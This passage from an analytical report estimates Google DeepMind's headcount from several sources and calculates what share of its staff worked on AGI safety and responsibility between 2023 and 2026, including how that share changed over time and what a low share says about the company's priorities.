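Revelio's series may still show the right trend if it misses a similar proportion of staff each year. If The Information's figure of 5,600 had also grown by 33%, Google DeepMind would have had about 7,500 people in March 2026. That makes the blog's figure of 7,600 believable but doesn't confirm it.

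| Date | Total | Source | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 2,500 | The Information | May not include Google Brain |
| March 2025 or earlier | 5,600 | The Information | Includes teams from elsewhere in Google |
| August 2025 | 6,000 | Oninvest, from The Wall Street Journal | Round number |
| March 2026 | 4,013 | Revelio Labs | Probably misses many transferred staff |
| March 2026 | 7,600 | *Google DeepMind After the Merger* | Unknown origin |
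| Early 2026 | 8,000 | MokaHR | Unknown origin |

The total may have fallen since then. When Hassabis stepped back in August 2026, he and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. The number of people in those teams is unknown. The company and its employees also disagree about whom to count for some purposes. Some London staff are trying to form a union, and Nolan reported that they had clashed with Google over which employees the union would represent.

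Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 199,000 employees by the middle of 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. If Google DeepMind had about 7,600 people, it made up a little under 4% of Alphabet's workforce.

### The British accounts

DeepMind still exists as a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which files accounts every year, but the accounts don't include a headcount. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce. FutureSearch found no average number of employees in any of the accounts from 2019 to 2024.

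The company sells research and development to the rest of Alphabet, and other Alphabet companies charge it for the staff who do the work. Those charges are public, and the staff costs for 2022 and 2023 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024).

| Year | Staff and related costs | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £594.5 million | |
| 2023 | £826.2 million | +39% |
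| 2024 | £1,011.9 million | +22% |

Estimating headcount from these sums requires the average cost of an employee, which the accounts don't include. The 2024 bill would pay for about 2,000 people at £500,000 each, or nearly 3,400 at £300,000. FutureSearch cites estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 staff in Britain, which would mean an average of roughly £500,000 to £1 million each. That is possible, especially if the costs include shares, because AI companies were competing hard for researchers that year. But with the average this uncertain, the bill alone gives little information about headcount.

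The accounts also show that the company's administrative expenses fell from £1,391 million in 2023 to £1,114 million in 2024, but this is not a sign that the laboratory was shrinking. Staff costs rose by £186 million, while all the other expenses fell from about £564 million to £102 million. The directors attribute the overall fall to lower charges from other Alphabet companies.

Even an exact staff count for this company would cover only part of Google DeepMind, because the company had no branches outside the United Kingdom and Revelio places 56% of the laboratory's staff in North America. The merger with Google Brain changed who worked together and who managed them, but the directors wrote that it had no effect on the company's operations.

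### The safety teams' share

The 30 to 50 range dates from August 2024, so a fair estimate of the safety teams' share requires Google DeepMind's total headcount for that month. The nearest reliable totals are from early 2023 and March 2025, so the August 2024 total has to be interpolated. It comes to about 4,400 people if the laboratory grew by the same percentage every month from March 2023, or about 4,700 if it added the same number of people every month.

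Actual growth was probably less smooth, because whole teams arrived at once. If 500 of the 5,600 people joined at once in the winter of 2024–25 and the rest of the headcount grew at a steady percentage rate, the August total would have been about 4,100. A team of 50 would then have been 1.2% of the laboratory instead of 1.1%. Using a team size of 30 instead of 50 changes the percentage more than this.

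| Total used | People in it | Share if the team had 30 | Share if the team had 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, August 2024, interpolated | 4,400 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind, March 2025 | 5,600 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Google DeepMind, third quarter of 2024, Revelio | 2,517 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Google DeepMind, March 2026, *Google DeepMind After the Merger* | 7,600 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, mid-2026 | 199,000 | 0.015% | 0.025% |

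The first row is the best estimate because both of its numbers describe the same month. The second row divides the team's size in August 2024 by the laboratory's headcount seven months later, after the laboratory had grown, so it understates the share. The fourth row understates it even more for the same reason. If ASAT had grown by 15% a year since August 2024, it would have had about 37 to 62 people in March 2026, which is 0.5% to 0.8% of 7,600.

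Revelio's total also covers the right period, but it makes the safety teams' share look too high. The total is too small if Revelio missed many transferred employees, whereas the researcher who gave the 30 to 50 range presumably counted safety staff from every part of the old organisation.

Including the 90 responsibility staff, who in August 2026 were about to leave the laboratory, changes the safety share much more than the choice between these totals does. With ASAT at its 2024 size, the two groups together had 120 to 140 people, which is 2.1% to 2.5% of 5,600 or 1.6% to 1.8% of 7,600. The 7,600 total is closer to the right date, but the responsibility team does a lot of work unrelated to severe risks.

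The 2026 reorganisation could have raised AGI safety's share of Google DeepMind's headcount while lowering the combined share working on safety and responsibility. Suppose the laboratory had 7,600 people and the departing teams had 1,000, including the 90 on the responsibility team. A 50-person ASAT would go from 0.66% of the laboratory to 0.76% without hiring anybody. The combined share would fall by more than half, from 1.8% to 0.76%, because only ASAT would remain.

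Alphabet's headcount is a poor denominator for most purposes because it includes people who sell advertising and run data centres. On the 2024 range, between one in 4,000 and one in 6,600 Alphabet employees belonged to the AGI safety teams. Alphabet's headcount is the right denominator for a count of safety staff across the whole of Google. That count would include engineers in product and security teams, so dividing it by Google DeepMind's headcount would exaggerate the share.

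### Whether the share has risen

ASAT grew by a factor of 1.90 between the start of 2023 and 20 August 2024, or about 48% a year. According to The Information's figures, the whole laboratory grew by a factor of 2.24 over two years, or about 50% a year. If these figures are accurate, the safety teams grew about as fast as the laboratory, and their share of its headcount hardly changed.

The difference of two percentage points isn't meaningful, because the periods overlap but don't match and both of Google DeepMind's totals look rounded. Transfers are a bigger problem for the comparison. If 1,000 of the 3,100 people Google DeepMind gained had come with teams from elsewhere in Google, its growth without them would have been only 36% a year, slower than ASAT's. But some of ASAT's growth may also have come from transfers, so excluding them only from Google DeepMind's growth would skew the comparison.

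Revelio's figures, by contrast, imply that Google DeepMind had about 1,720 employees at the end of 2022 and 2,517 in the third quarter of 2024, a rise of 46%. ASAT grew by 90% over the same period, so the safety teams' share of the laboratory would have risen by about 30%, for example from 1.0% to 1.3%. However, Revelio's series probably leaves out much of the laboratory's growth.

Comparing the safety teams with researchers and engineers alone avoids some of these problems, because it leaves out most of the people who joined to run products. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the British firm Zeki Data showing that Google DeepMind's research and engineering headcount had grown by about 27% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, both of which started much smaller.

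Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists, machine learning engineers and people with the title "member of technical staff". It left out managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and nontechnical staff. This comes closer than any of the totals above to counting the people who could do safety research, but the criteria still differ from those for membership of ASAT. Zeki might exclude Shah as a manager, though any sensible count of ASAT would include him.

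The method will also miss people who leave little trace online. This affects a growth rate less than a total, as long as Zeki misses the same proportion every year. But that proportion may have risen, because Google DeepMind made it harder in 2025 for researchers to publish some kinds of work, and a new recruit without papers may be harder to find than a colleague who joined in 2021. If so, Zeki's growth rate would be too low.

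ASAT's growth rate of 48% a year can't be compared directly with the 27% for research staff, because the two figures cover different periods. The 27% is an average over several years, most of which ASAT's growth rates don't cover, and hiring was much stronger relative to departures at the start of those years than at the end. If research staff had grown by exactly 27% a year throughout, ASAT's share of them would have risen by 29% between the start of 2023 and August 2024.

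The Zeki data are also consistent with growth of 45% a year for two years followed by 11% a year for another two, which averages the same 27%. If growth roughly followed that pattern, the laboratory's research staff grew almost as fast as ASAT in 2023 and 2024, and the safety share barely changed.

DeepMind's British accounts, which are only a weak check, show that staff costs rose by 39% in 2023, the same percentage as ASAT's headcount. Staff costs also depend on pay, so the exact match is a coincidence, but it suggests that the safety team's growth in 2023 was not exceptional within the organisation. In 2024 staff costs rose by 22%, while ASAT had already grown by 37% by August. ASAT may have grown faster than the laboratory as a whole that year, unless it lost people in the autumn or London was growing more slowly than the rest of the laboratory.

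No such comparison is possible for the period since August 2024. To keep up with Zeki's figure of 27% a year, ASAT would have needed 48 to 81 people by August 2026. If ASAT grew by 15% a year instead, which fits better with what Shah said about hiring, its share of the researchers would have fallen by nearly a fifth. Hiring across the laboratory had also slowed by then, so ASAT may have needed less than 27% a year to keep up.

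### What a low share is evidence of

Critics take a share of about 1% as a sign that safety is a low priority. Olson was making this point with the comparison to a rounding error. Staff are expensive, and Google DeepMind chose to have between 88 and 147 employees for each one on its AGI safety teams. The laboratory grew by about 3,100 people in two years, and ASAT grew by 14 to 24 during much of that time. One might expect a company that believed AGI was close and might be catastrophic to put a larger share of its staff on safety.

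Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets, according to *Google DeepMind After the Merger*. If 50 safety researchers cost $1 million each, a made-up but plausible figure, their combined cost would be about 0.03% of that. The two sums aren't alternatives, because safety researchers and Google's cloud customers also use the data centres. But the comparison strongly suggests that Google could afford a bigger team.

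The total headcount includes many people who do no research. Revelio puts 42% of the laboratory's staff in engineering and the rest in finance, operations, sales and marketing. These categories are crude, and it isn't clear which one includes research scientists. If 42% of the 4,400 people in August 2024 were technical staff, the AGI safety teams made up 1.6% to 2.7% of them. That is more than double their share of the total headcount, but still small.

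This reply is more persuasive about changes in the share over time. When the Gemini chatbot team joined Google DeepMind, the safety teams' share fell because total headcount grew, so the drop is poor evidence that the company's commitment to safety fell.

Google's reply, relayed by Blueprint for Free Speech, is that many teams work on safety, but the company has not said how many people are on them. A 5% share, an arbitrary but respectable level, would be 280 people in a laboratory of 5,600. ASAT and the responsibility team account for 120 to 140, so Gemini Safety and the other teams would need at least another 140. They may well have that many, but a sceptic has no reason to assume so. Even then, the 5% would cover safety and responsibility in general, so it wouldn't answer a complaint about existential risk.

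ASAT's leading role in the Frontier Safety Framework suggests that its influence may be out of proportion to its size. Some safety work doesn't need to grow with the company. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities, for example, takes about the same effort however many products use the model. Other work, such as monitoring how people use each product, does grow, but Google seems to have given much of it to teams outside ASAT.

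This is the best of the replies, but it is about influence rather than headcount, and none of the figures for Google DeepMind shows whether ASAT can delay a model's release or only advise. Knowing how often ASAT's findings had changed or delayed a release would be more informative.

The share could also rise only so quickly. For ASAT alone to make up 5% of a laboratory that stayed at 5,600 people, it would need 280 people. A team of 30 to 50 people growing at 48% a year would take four to six years to reach that size. At 25% a year, closer to the pace at which Shah worried that growth could start to backfire, it would take eight to ten. A low share in any one year therefore partly reflects how few people worked on AGI safety several years earlier. Google bears some responsibility for that, since it has owned DeepMind since 2014, but it could not have fixed the low share in 2024 just by approving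 a bigger budget.

The same limit applies to rivals, which makes their safety teams' shares of staff hard to compare. If Anthropic's research staff really grew by 152% a year, a safety team of 40 there would have needed 61 more people within a year to keep its share of research staff. At Google DeepMind's growth rate of 27%, a team of the same size would have needed 11. Anthropic could therefore have hired several times as many safety researchers as Google DeepMind even as their share of its research staff fell.
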